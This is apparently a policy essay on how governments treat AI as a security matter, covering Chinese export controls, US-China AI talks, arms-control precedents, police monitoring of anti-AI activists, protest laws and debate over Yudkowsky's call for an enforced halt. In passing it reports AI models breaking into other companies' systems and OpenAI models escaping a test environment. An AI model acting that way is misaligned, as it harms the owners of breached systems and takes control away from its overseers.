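On October 16, 2026, China proposed new limits on exporting 40 technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban exporting the core technology of AI models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or core government work.

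It would leave many AI exports alone. People abroad could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

Chinese officials said the export restrictions were meant to protect national security and prevent "misuse and abuse" (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the draft restrictions as routine management aimed at no particular country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributed them to competition with Washington.

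Western campaigns for a halt don't appear to have influenced China's controls. The list includes solar panels, which pose no existential risk, and this suggests that China wants to protect industries in which it does well. The American chip controls are a more likely influence, since they showed how one country can use its lead in a technology against another. To the extent that safety researchers helped bring about the American controls, they may have contributed indirectly to China's.

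### Talks between Trump and Xi

Securitization can lead to dialogue as well as rivalry, as the 2026 talks between the United States and China suggest. Their first attempt, in Beijing in May, ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they held their first formal AI dialogue, even while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The leaders then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's account of the meeting also mentioned jointly preventing misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

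After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, and the United States was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

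Military self-interest is enough to explain the November agreement. Neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, and Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Safety warnings might have had more influence on the September channel, but Trump was calling himself the "Hoax Buster" that month, so he at least didn't want to seem swayed by them. The summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, gave both governments a practical reason to talk that didn't depend on theories about superintelligence.

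The talks are still far from producing a limit on AI development, but they show that two governments can treat AI as a security contest and discuss its dangers in the same month. That is the best recent evidence against the simplest version of the worry.

### When security officials chose restraint

The Cold War offers stronger evidence. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells emphasize that national security was the main motive. American officials worried that their own research would help other countries get these weapons. Ending the program to protect the United States also made the world safer.

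They think AI policy could work the same way. A government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps the models from terrorists. A government that fears AI-designed diseases might require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would protect people in every country.

But biological weapons were unusually easy for a superpower to give up. They act slowly, they can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. No large industry depended on them. AI, by contrast, is useful to armies now, and companies expect to earn enormous sums from it. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing.

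The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water avoided the problem of cheating because countries could detect such tests from far away. It also had public alarm behind it, because campaigners had drawn attention to radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments a year earlier. The treaty is a good precedent for advocates who think public fear can help diplomats, but it reduced fallout without stopping the arms race. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

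An agreement on AI would be harder to verify than a ban on open-air nuclear tests, because the same chips can run a chatbot or a weapons program. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly, partly for this reason. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

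*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines why governments failed to bring the atomic bomb under international control after 1945. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was, according to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post about the paper. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapon. Similarly, a consensus on the danger of AI might form only after militaries have built their plans around AI, which is an argument for raising the alarm early, even at some risk of a race.

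In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a treaty that put humanity's survival first would safeguard people or globalize power, since monitoring every data center in the world would require powers that no institution has today.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that results depend more on what officials fear than on whom they want to protect. An official who mainly fears China will want better AI sooner, while one who mainly fears that American AI will escape American control has a selfish reason to slow down. Militaries gave up biological weapons partly because the weapons could infect their own troops. The broken test environments of 2026 support a similar argument about AI, which advocates can make to a defense ministry without appealing to concern for humanity as a whole.

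## How governments and companies respond to disruptive and violent opposition

The officials who worry about a rival country's AI also protect data centers, executives and politicians at home, and some of them now watch people who oppose AI. This surveillance can expand in small steps from a violent few to lawful critics. After an attack, agencies create a category broad enough to cover the next attacker. Officers looking for people who fit it start recording ordinary protest as a warning sign, and legislators and prosecutors add new powers and charges. Some supporters leave because protest has become riskier, while others grow more determined. For AI, there is good evidence that agencies have created a broad category and recorded ordinary protest, but much less evidence that new powers or a loss of supporters have followed.

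### National Security Presidential Memorandum 7

The broadest category predates the April 2026 attack on Altman's home and was a response to violence unrelated to AI. In September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). The memorandum, published in full in the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), attributes recent political violence to organized campaigns and lists "anti-capitalism" among the beliefs behind them.

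The memorandum directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate people who recruit or radicalize others for political violence, and the funders and employees of organizations that help them. The Treasury must trace the money, and the tax authorities must ensure no tax-exempt group finances such violence. The attorney general's list of domestic terrorism priorities must include politically motivated "trespass", alongside rioting and assault.

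NSPM-7 does not mention AI. It orders investigations of violence and intimidation, not of opinions, and agencies must still obey existing law. American law also has no procedure for banning domestic groups as terrorist organizations, though it has one for foreign groups. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) nevertheless warned that the memorandum added nonprofits and activists to the president's list of internal enemies.

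A blockade of an AI company's lobby can count as politically motivated trespass. If prosecutors treated one as a terrorism priority, investigators could ask who organized it and who paid for it. The memorandum directs them to ask suspects both questions before any plea deal. The shared funders Leicht worries about would then be a legal problem as well as a political one, because a foundation that supported both the blockaders and a think tank might have to hand over its records. There is no public sign that this has happened to an AI group.

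### Protest as a warning sign

In May 2026, WIRED reported on internal documents about "anti-tech extremism" from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the country's fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reported that the documents run to more than 1,000 pages and that there are roughly 80 fusion centers. According to Android Authority, WIRED's reporter, Daniel Boguslaw, found no mention of anti-tech violent extremism in any public FBI or Homeland Security document.

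The category of "anti-tech extremists" is broad. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* quotes a New York counterterrorism bureau that expected AI to cause enough chaos over the next five years to fuel large protests. The bureau said these might turn into unrest and extremist violence. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania named foreign governments, criminals and environmental extremists as possible attackers of data centers. At least one center listed photographing a data center as suspicious activity. Someone planning an attack might well take photographs, but so might a journalist or a neighbor preparing to object to the building permit.

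The clearest example of officials treating lawful protest as a warning sign is a Philadelphia fusion center's bulletin dated December 4, 2025, four months before anyone attacked Altman's home. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) quotes the bulletin's list of signs that the threat was rising, which included small acts of vandalism but also calls for boycotts, "disruptive First Amendment activity" and widespread criticism of higher electricity bills. The First Amendment protects most of these activities.

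Analysts cited in the bulletin an anarchist blog that called for a "Butlerian Jihad", a revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centers. More alarmingly, commenters on the meme had named a proposed Amazon site as a potential target, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) reports that other users had talked about visiting data centers with explosives. The analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat and said they knew of no specific plan.

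The U.S. Capitol Police, who protect Congress, produced a similar note in April after the shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home. According to Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*, the police quoted violent social media posts in the note but concluded that the two worst were not actionable threats. They also wrote that they were not investigating any threat to a member of Congress over data centers. They sent the note to fusion centers across the country anyway.

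Public meetings can attract police attention too. 404 Media obtained briefings that warned officers about a national week of action against license plate cameras. The week consisted mostly of public meetings and protests. Opponents of data centers also do much of their work at public meetings, so police attention of this kind would affect them as well.

Boguslaw wrote the WIRED story and gave Klippenstein the Capitol Police note, so much of what the public knows about this monitoring comes from one reporter's sources. The quotations are strong evidence because the agencies wrote the documents. Readers can learn little from this selection of documents about how much of their time analysts spend on AI, or whether any officer acted on what they wrote.

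### The agencies' case

The agencies have real crimes to worry about. Besides the two attacks in April, the Capitol Police note cited Seth Pendley, whom the FBI arrested in 2021 for plotting to blow up a data center in Virginia. The U.S. Capitol Police investigated 14,938 threats and other worrying statements or behavior directed at Congress in 2025, the third straight annual increase, though presumably few concerned AI. If a fusion center had ignored posts about explosives and someone had then bombed the site, the public would reasonably have asked why it ignored them.

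Sgt. Eric Gripp, a Philadelphia police spokesman, said such reports are meant to give officers "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as criminal. That fairly describes most of the bulletin. Reading public posts isn't legally a search, and more frequent patrols past a data center harm no one.

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate screening method would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people complain online about data centers and ten of them will eventually attack something. A method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, and fewer than one flagged person in 1,000 would be dangerous. Flagging people who criticize electricity bills would work far worse, because many harmless people do this and there is no reason to think that attackers do it more.

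Those errors do little harm if a flag leads only to an extra patrol, but much more if it leads to an FBI visit, a file that affects someone for years, or a harsher charge after an arrest at a sit-in. Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are often about vague or innocent behavior and let officers see what they want to see.

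### Companies that monitor activists

In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The report relied mainly on a job posting and a podcast. The posting sought an intelligence specialist to investigate global threats, and listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. On the podcast, recorded in 2025, an Anthropic security manager said a contractor called Samdesk had given an hour's warning that a protest would start early. Anthropic then sent an executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

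Anthropic didn't respond to *The American Prospect*. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks concerning behavior through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. In one case, it told San Francisco police about a man who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing internal policy.

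Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* took the report as proof of a system for watching dissenters, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Steering an executive around a demonstration is ordinary security work, and few companies would ignore a customer who claimed to have a rifle and a target. "Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term, though a manager did describe the goal as "predictive and preventative" work. The job posting is more troubling because it treats activism as a type of threat, but it doesn't show whom the company tracks or what it records about them.

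AI companies also have access to information that oil companies don't, because millions of people tell chatbots about their fears and plans. An activist might use Claude to draft a leaflet about Anthropic. A legal expert quoted by Common Dreams thinks that as AI companies become more hated, they will face pressure to report people to the police even when they know some of them are harmless. A company would face public outrage if it failed to report someone who later carried out an attack, but a harmless user visited by the police might never find out why.

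### Laws that could apply to AI protesters

No American law written specifically for AI protest appears to have passed, but older laws may already apply. ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker* counted 356 bills restricting protest in 45 states between January 2017 and October 2025, of which 55 became law. Many increase penalties for trespass on "critical infrastructure", a category that at first mostly meant oil and gas pipelines. Florida's 2024 law, for example, includes telecommunications facilities. Entering one with a no-trespassing sign can bring five years in prison, compared with at most 60 days for most trespass on private property.

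Louisiana's *HB No. 507* (2024) lists "data network facilities" and their construction sites as critical infrastructure, and unauthorized entry carries up to five years in prison. An AI data center would probably count, though no court seems to have ruled on this. Since August 2026, unauthorized entry can also be the basis for a terrorism charge, which carries five to 20 years at hard labor, according to *Louisiana HB 429* (2026), a summary from PRIA's legislative tracker. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to intimidate civilians or to influence the government by intimidation or coercion. No legislator voted against HB 429.

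Prosecutors would have difficulty proving that intent against people who sat down peacefully at a construction site. But a defendant who faces at least five years if convicted of terrorism may plead guilty to trespass rather than risk a trial.

Neither law appears to be a reaction to AI protest. The 2026 terrorism bill also extended protection to oil fields and drinking water. Separately, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026) added airports and military bases to the state's critical infrastructure. AI protesters may be the next group to which such laws apply.

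A Republican bill in Congress would let companies that own data centers buy anti-drone weapons. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the bill followed investors' warnings about domestic terrorism. The bill wouldn't restrict protest, but it shows that legislators can take up the industry's fears even without a successful attack on a data center.

AI safety advocates may be helping to extend these protections. Boguslaw reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure. He calls the group an AI booster, but its president, Brad Carson, also helped found Public First, which campaigns for stronger safeguards. People who fear that spies will steal a dangerous model have good reason to want better security at AI companies. A federal designation wouldn't by itself make trespass a felony, but it would give state legislators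 an easy argument for adding AI laboratories to their lists.

### Two earlier crackdowns

In the 1990s and early 2000s, cells of the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front burned American laboratories, ski resort buildings and car dealerships. According to the FBI, animal rights and environmental extremists claimed responsibility for more than 1,200 crimes between 1990 and mid-2004. These attacks killed nobody, but in 2005 a senior FBI official called the movement the country's leading domestic terrorism threat.

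The campaign Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty tried to close an animal testing company by targeting its insurers, banks and customers. Its American organizers ran a website that published the home addresses of people connected to the company and celebrated vandalism against them. In November 2006, President George W. Bush signed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which extended a 1992 law to cover threats against companies that did business with an animal enterprise. The penalties were up to five years in prison for putting someone in reasonable fear of injury and up to life if someone died.

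Insulate Britain began blocking the M25 in September 2021. Within about two months, the British government had proposed new protest offenses as late additions to an existing bill. The House of Lords rejected them in January 2022, but the government brought most of them back that May, when Just Stop Oil was already blocking oil terminals. The resulting Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to things (up to six months in prison), interfere with key national infrastructure (up to 12 months) or dig tunnels (up to three years).

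Most of the longest sentences in both countries came under other laws:

| Year | Who and what for | Law | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Six organizers of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty | Animal Enterprise Protection Act 1992 | 6 years |
| 2007 | Members of an Earth Liberation Front cell, for arson | Existing arson and conspiracy laws | 13 years |
| 2016 | Kevin Johnson, for freeing about 2,000 minks | Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act 2006 | 3 years |
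| 2023 | Two Just Stop Oil climbers who closed a bridge over the Thames | Public nuisance, under a 2022 act | 3 years |
| 2023 | Stephen Gingell, for joining a slow march on a London road | Public Order Act 2023 | 6 months |
| 2024 | Five planners of the 2022 protests on the M25 gantries | Public nuisance, under the 2022 act | 5 years, cut to 4 on appeal |

The American arsonists and harassers went to prison under other laws, so the 2006 act mainly affected less serious conduct. In 2009 the FBI arrested four Californians under the act over protests at university researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the case the next year because the indictment didn't explain what each of them had done. Five other activists sued, saying fear of the act had kept them from lawful protest, but they lost because they couldn't show anyone was likely to prosecute them.

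Within days, the British act affected people with no connection to climate protest. It took effect just before the coronation of Charles III in May 2023. On coronation day, police arrested six members of Republic, a group that wants to abolish the monarchy. Officers suspected that the straps for the group's placards were for locking on, although Republic had discussed its plans with police beforehand. The police later released the six without charge and expressed regret.

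### Tactics or lobbying?

Activists' tactics influenced what both laws covered. Congress protected suppliers and insurers after campaigners targeted them, and Britain created its tunneling offense after activists dug under a London square to delay a railway. The timing in Britain is especially strong evidence of this influence, because ministers acted within weeks of the motorway blockades.

But lobbyists had been working toward such laws for years. The National Association for Biomedical Research and the fur industry pressed for the American act, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of state legislators and companies, had published a model law on "animal and ecological terrorism" in 2003. In Britain, the think tank Policy Exchange called for tougher protest laws in a 2019 report on Extinction Rebellion. The think tank had received $30,000 from ExxonMobil in 2017, and Rishi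 Sunak later said that its work had helped the government draft the legislation.

Lobbying probably mattered more in the United States than in Britain, though nobody can divide the responsibility precisely. Existing law could already punish the worst American offenses, and the industry had asked for the word "terrorism". British ministers faced pressure from angry motorists and might have acted without a think tank's prompting. Lobbying can also spread a law to places far from the protest that prompted it, as when Florida adopted felony penalties for trespass near pipelines years after the big pipeline protests in North Dakota.

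The AI industry can easily afford this kind of lobbying and has already spent heavily on the midterms. But the public isn't angry at protesters, because blocking an office door delays few bystanders. Arrests at Anthropic's headquarters are therefore less likely to produce a new law than an attack on a data center that cuts off services people use every day.

### Could a crackdown make violence more likely?

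One theory traces anti-AI violence to three kinds of grievance. People lose jobs or pay higher bills while others profit. Governments fail to control AI, or use it to watch and kill people. AI also harms individuals and weakens their communities. In each case it can be hard to say who is responsible. An algorithm may refuse someone's benefits under rules that strangers wrote months earlier, and a company may automate a job without anyone intending to hurt the worker. Angry people may then attack visible targets, such as a chief executive, a councilman who supported a data center, or the building itself.

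AI also changes faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems do, so people may decide that they can't get help by legal means. In classic theories of political violence, that belief is one of the most consistent conditions for grievances to turn violent. If police treat complaints about electricity bills as a sign of extremism, they give people another reason to think so. If these theories are right, a broad crackdown on opposition to AI would speed up the violence it was meant to prevent.

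The theory's proponents acknowledge that hundreds of millions of people have some of these grievances, yet only a handful are accused of attacking anyone over AI. The grievances are at most necessary for violence, and something else must explain why so few people act.

The historical evidence is also inconclusive. English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811, and machine breaking seems to have declined in later decades as Parliament introduced welfare and labor laws. But Parliament also made frame breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. Earth Liberation Front arsons became much rarer after the arrests that began in late 2005, which suggests that prosecution can work when it targets the people who set the fires. The theory is a more plausible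 warning about the Philadelphia bulletin's list of signs than about the trial of a man accused of throwing a firebomb.

### Sympathy for protesters

Heavy-handed policing can also help a movement. Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests won the most favorable coverage and public support when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. Organizers in Birmingham, Alabama, planned for this in 1963. They expected the police commissioner, Bull Connor, to overreact, and newspapers around the world printed pictures of his officers' dogs and fire hoses.

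Harsh responses to protesters do not always help their cause. In the German experiment by Joly and colleagues, violence from angry drivers did not increase approval of the blockaders. UN officials and well-known artists protested against the prison terms for the M25 planners, but Labour has kept the Public Order Act since taking power in 2024. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won because the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licenses. The threat of years in prison had surely made recruitment harder, too.

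Early signs of sympathy for opponents of AI cross party lines. A columnist for The Blaze called it "disgraceful" for police to silence Americans on behalf of big technology companies, in an article that also complained about left-wing violence. A Gallup poll found that about seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center built near their homes, so a police report that treats such opposition as suspicious is an insult to a large majority.

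Most of that sympathy is for residents who worry about noise and electricity bills. Tom's Hardware reports that police arrested someone for speaking a few seconds past the time limit at a public hearing. Far more people can imagine doing that than blocking a laboratory's doors to prevent extinction. AI safety groups might gain some of the residents' sympathy by campaigning beside them, but police would then find it easier to justify putting both groups in the same category.

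## Do extreme demands widen what politicians will consider?

A campaigner might accept hostile police bulletins and the loss of some allies if drastic demands made serious AI laws easier to pass. Defenders of such demands often say the demands do this by widening the Overton window. People now use that phrase for several different claims, and the best-known one doesn't come from Overton.

### What Overton claimed

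Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he observed that the possible policies on any topic form a scale from the least government intervention to the most, and that politicians can safely support only a few neighboring policies on it. In education, for example, the scale runs from no government involvement to federal control of every school, and almost no American politician supports either extreme. After Overton died in 2003, his colleagues named the idea the Overton window and taught it to other think tanks, according to Lehman (2009), then the center's president.

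The theory is mostly about cautious politicians, who back what voters will tolerate, so policy tends to follow opinion. The window can slide, widen or shrink, usually as values slowly change, and Lehman calls a politician who moves it single-handedly "a rare and special case". In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, he adds that no single mechanism moves the window, but moving it always requires persuading people to prefer a new policy or at least accept it. A crisis can help a lot, as in 2020, when many voters accepted business closures and travel bans that they would have rejected a few weeks earlier.

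On Overton's account, an extreme proposal that persuades nobody does not move the window. Nothing in his account implies that an outrageous demand makes milder versions acceptable, an idea that political bloggers popularized in the 2000s.

The theory is also hard to test, because the usual evidence that a policy was inside the window is that politicians supported it. And AI policies don't fit neatly on one scale. Limits on chip exports and a duty to publish safety tests are both government intervention, but a senator can want one and not the other.

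### Comparison, bargaining and speaking up

Researchers have tested three more specific ways in which an extreme demand might help. One is to make other proposals seem moderate by comparison. A voter might put herself at 5 on a scale from 0 (no AI rules) to 10 (the strictest rules she has heard of). She places voluntary promises by companies at 3 and a safety testing law at 8, so the promises are closer to her view. Then she hears about a worldwide shutdown, which becomes her new 10, and the testing law now seems more like a 6. If the promises stay near 3, she will prefer the law, even though she still puts herself at 5.

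In six US survey experiments published in 2017, showing people an extreme policy next to milder ones made the mild policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. People's own views on the issue showed no sign of changing. In three experiments in Israel, candidates also looked more centrist beside a more extreme one.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Simpson and colleagues that a radical agenda gave moderate groups no detectable help, but those experiments measured support for groups rather than policies. A voter can come to support a testing law without liking the people who lobby for it, and that may be enough to pass the law. A bigger problem is that both sides can benefit from contrast with a more extreme position. Some people in the AI industry want almost no rules, and voluntary promises look like a sensible middle ground compared with that.

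Another possible mechanism is bargaining, in which someone refuses a large request and then feels obliged to grant a smaller one. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues asked college students to spend two hours taking juvenile delinquents to the zoo, and only 17% agreed. They first asked other students to counsel a young offender for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Among students who only heard the larger request described, 25% agreed to the trip, so comparing the two requests explained little of the gain by itself. Genschow and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and found similarly high rates of agreement.

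A second experiment in the 1975 paper is more relevant to AI. When one person made the large request and a different person made the small one, only about 10% agreed to the small request, compared with about 32% of those who heard it alone. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the drop could be chance, but there was no sign of a gain. The technique seems to work because the person asking has visibly backed down. If MIRI asks a senator for a global shutdown and a separate group asks for a testing law, neither group has backed down.

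An example from California fits better. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. A year later Newsom signed a less demanding bill by Wiener, SB 53, which mainly required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But Newsom had also commissioned an expert report in the meantime, and Anthropic endorsed the second bill, either of which may have influenced him. SB 1047 was also far milder than a shutdown treaty.

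Open speech can also show silent sympathizers that they aren't alone. Shortly before the 2016 election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (*From Extreme to Mainstream*, 2020) offered people in Republican states a chance to have money donated to an anti-immigration group. About 54% accepted when they thought the choice was anonymous, but only 34% when they expected a surveyor to learn of it. The gap disappeared among people who had first heard how popular Donald Trump was in their state. A second experiment found that people judge someone less harshly for voicing a view they dislike if most people around the speaker share it.

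In that study, people changed their behavior because they learned that many others agreed, which one outspoken writer can't demonstrate. Who speaks also seems to matter. PoliSciData summarizes an experiment in which the same anti-immigrant statements weakened norms of tolerance more when mainstream politicians made them than when radical-right politicians did. If AI is similar, a few words from a cautious senator could do more to widen what politicians will consider than a book by a famous pessimist. But both studies concern prejudice, and nobody seems to have done a similar study on fear of AI.

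### Airstrikes in *TIME*

The best-known extreme demand about AI appeared in an article by Yudkowsky that TIME published on March 29, 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just released its letter asking for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and set a ceiling on training that fell as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

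Yudkowsky meant force by states acting under an international agreement, not attacks by individuals. In notes he added over the next two days, he said he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate for a conventional strike. He also conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that a threat to bomb a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. Describing his proposal as "enforcing a treaty" is therefore accurate but makes it sound more ordinary than it was.

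Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt the policy, but he didn't mean the article as a bargaining tactic. He had heard that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build such a thing, and he thought they deserved to know what stopping it would take.

The article got attention quickly. A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a forum copy of the article, noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted the line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and she answered that the government had a process for managing AI's risks. Doocy's question was about the prediction, so it isn't evidence that the demand for airstrikes attracted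 the attention.

The airstrike proposal did prompt the hostile readings. Some critics said Yudkowsky had called for violence, and others said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Another commenter on the forum copy saw the call for preemptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, as a warning about where crude calculations of the greater good can lead.

People who worked on AI policy disagreed about how much damage the article did. Some considered its mention of airstrikes one of the worst things anyone had done to their field, and pointed to the mockery online. Someone familiar with Washington's security circles was puzzled by this, because the gaffe in those circles would be to call something a major threat and then rule out using force against it. On that view, the article's weakness was that it didn't explain details such as how anyone would track the chips or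 detect cheating. MIRI later tried to supply these details in a draft treaty.

It is probably impossible to establish whether the article widened the window in 2023, because a senator who started to worry about AI that spring had many possible reasons. The pause letter came out the same day as the article, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI methods, left Google to warn about the risks, and at the end of that month the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The article clearly didn't close the window, though, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed that statement two months after Yudkowsky was ridiculed for proposing airstrikes.

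### The book and a Harvard audience

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case for an international ban backed by force in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed it, which suggests that by then a respected public figure could associate himself with the warning without much harm to his reputation. But someone can find the book's account of the danger compelling without supporting the ban it proposes.

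*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how a live audience responded to the book's argument. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and Soares took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

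Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median only moved from one range to the next.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
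| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates and self-described experts did not, except for two who lowered theirs. The experts may have already heard the arguments or been better at seeing the flaws, but ten people are too few to tell.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

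The survey gives some evidence that a stark warning can persuade curious newcomers, at least for an hour. It has little bearing on the window, because nobody asked the audience about a shutdown or airstrikes. The only question about priorities was whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 93% agreed before Soares began.

### September 2026

The clearest change in what politicians would say came a year after the book. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Several Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%.

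Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was already pushing for a pause. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

Lichtenberg takes this as a sign that the window is open. That depends on which window he means, because Overton was describing policies and Cruz was talking about a danger. Someone can find AI frightening and still oppose regulating it, and Cruz had been a leading supporter of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. The British call for a treaty is better evidence, since it resembles what MIRI has asked for. None of these politicians proposed airstrikes. So it had become much safer for politicians to talk about extinction, and perhaps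 a little safer to support a halt.

Extreme demands may have contributed, but other explanations fit the timing better. Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar warning, and his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew about a million views in two days. By then the *TIME* article was almost three years old and the book had been out for five months. If extreme demands had been enough to prepare the public, Sharma's warning should have drawn more views.

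Several things changed between Sharma's post and Coxon's, and Lichtenberg emphasizes the growing opposition to data centers. Three separate polling and tracking efforts found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was a bad idea to build them rapidly. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict projects they had earlier welcomed. Politicians whose voters were already angry at the AI industry risked less by repeating a warning about it.

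AI systems had also become more capable and more obviously hard to control. Over the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, and AI company employees had issued the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Politicians can cite an actual incident more easily than a prediction. Fear of losing jobs may also have made people more receptive, though that fear was already widespread when Sharma's post got little notice.

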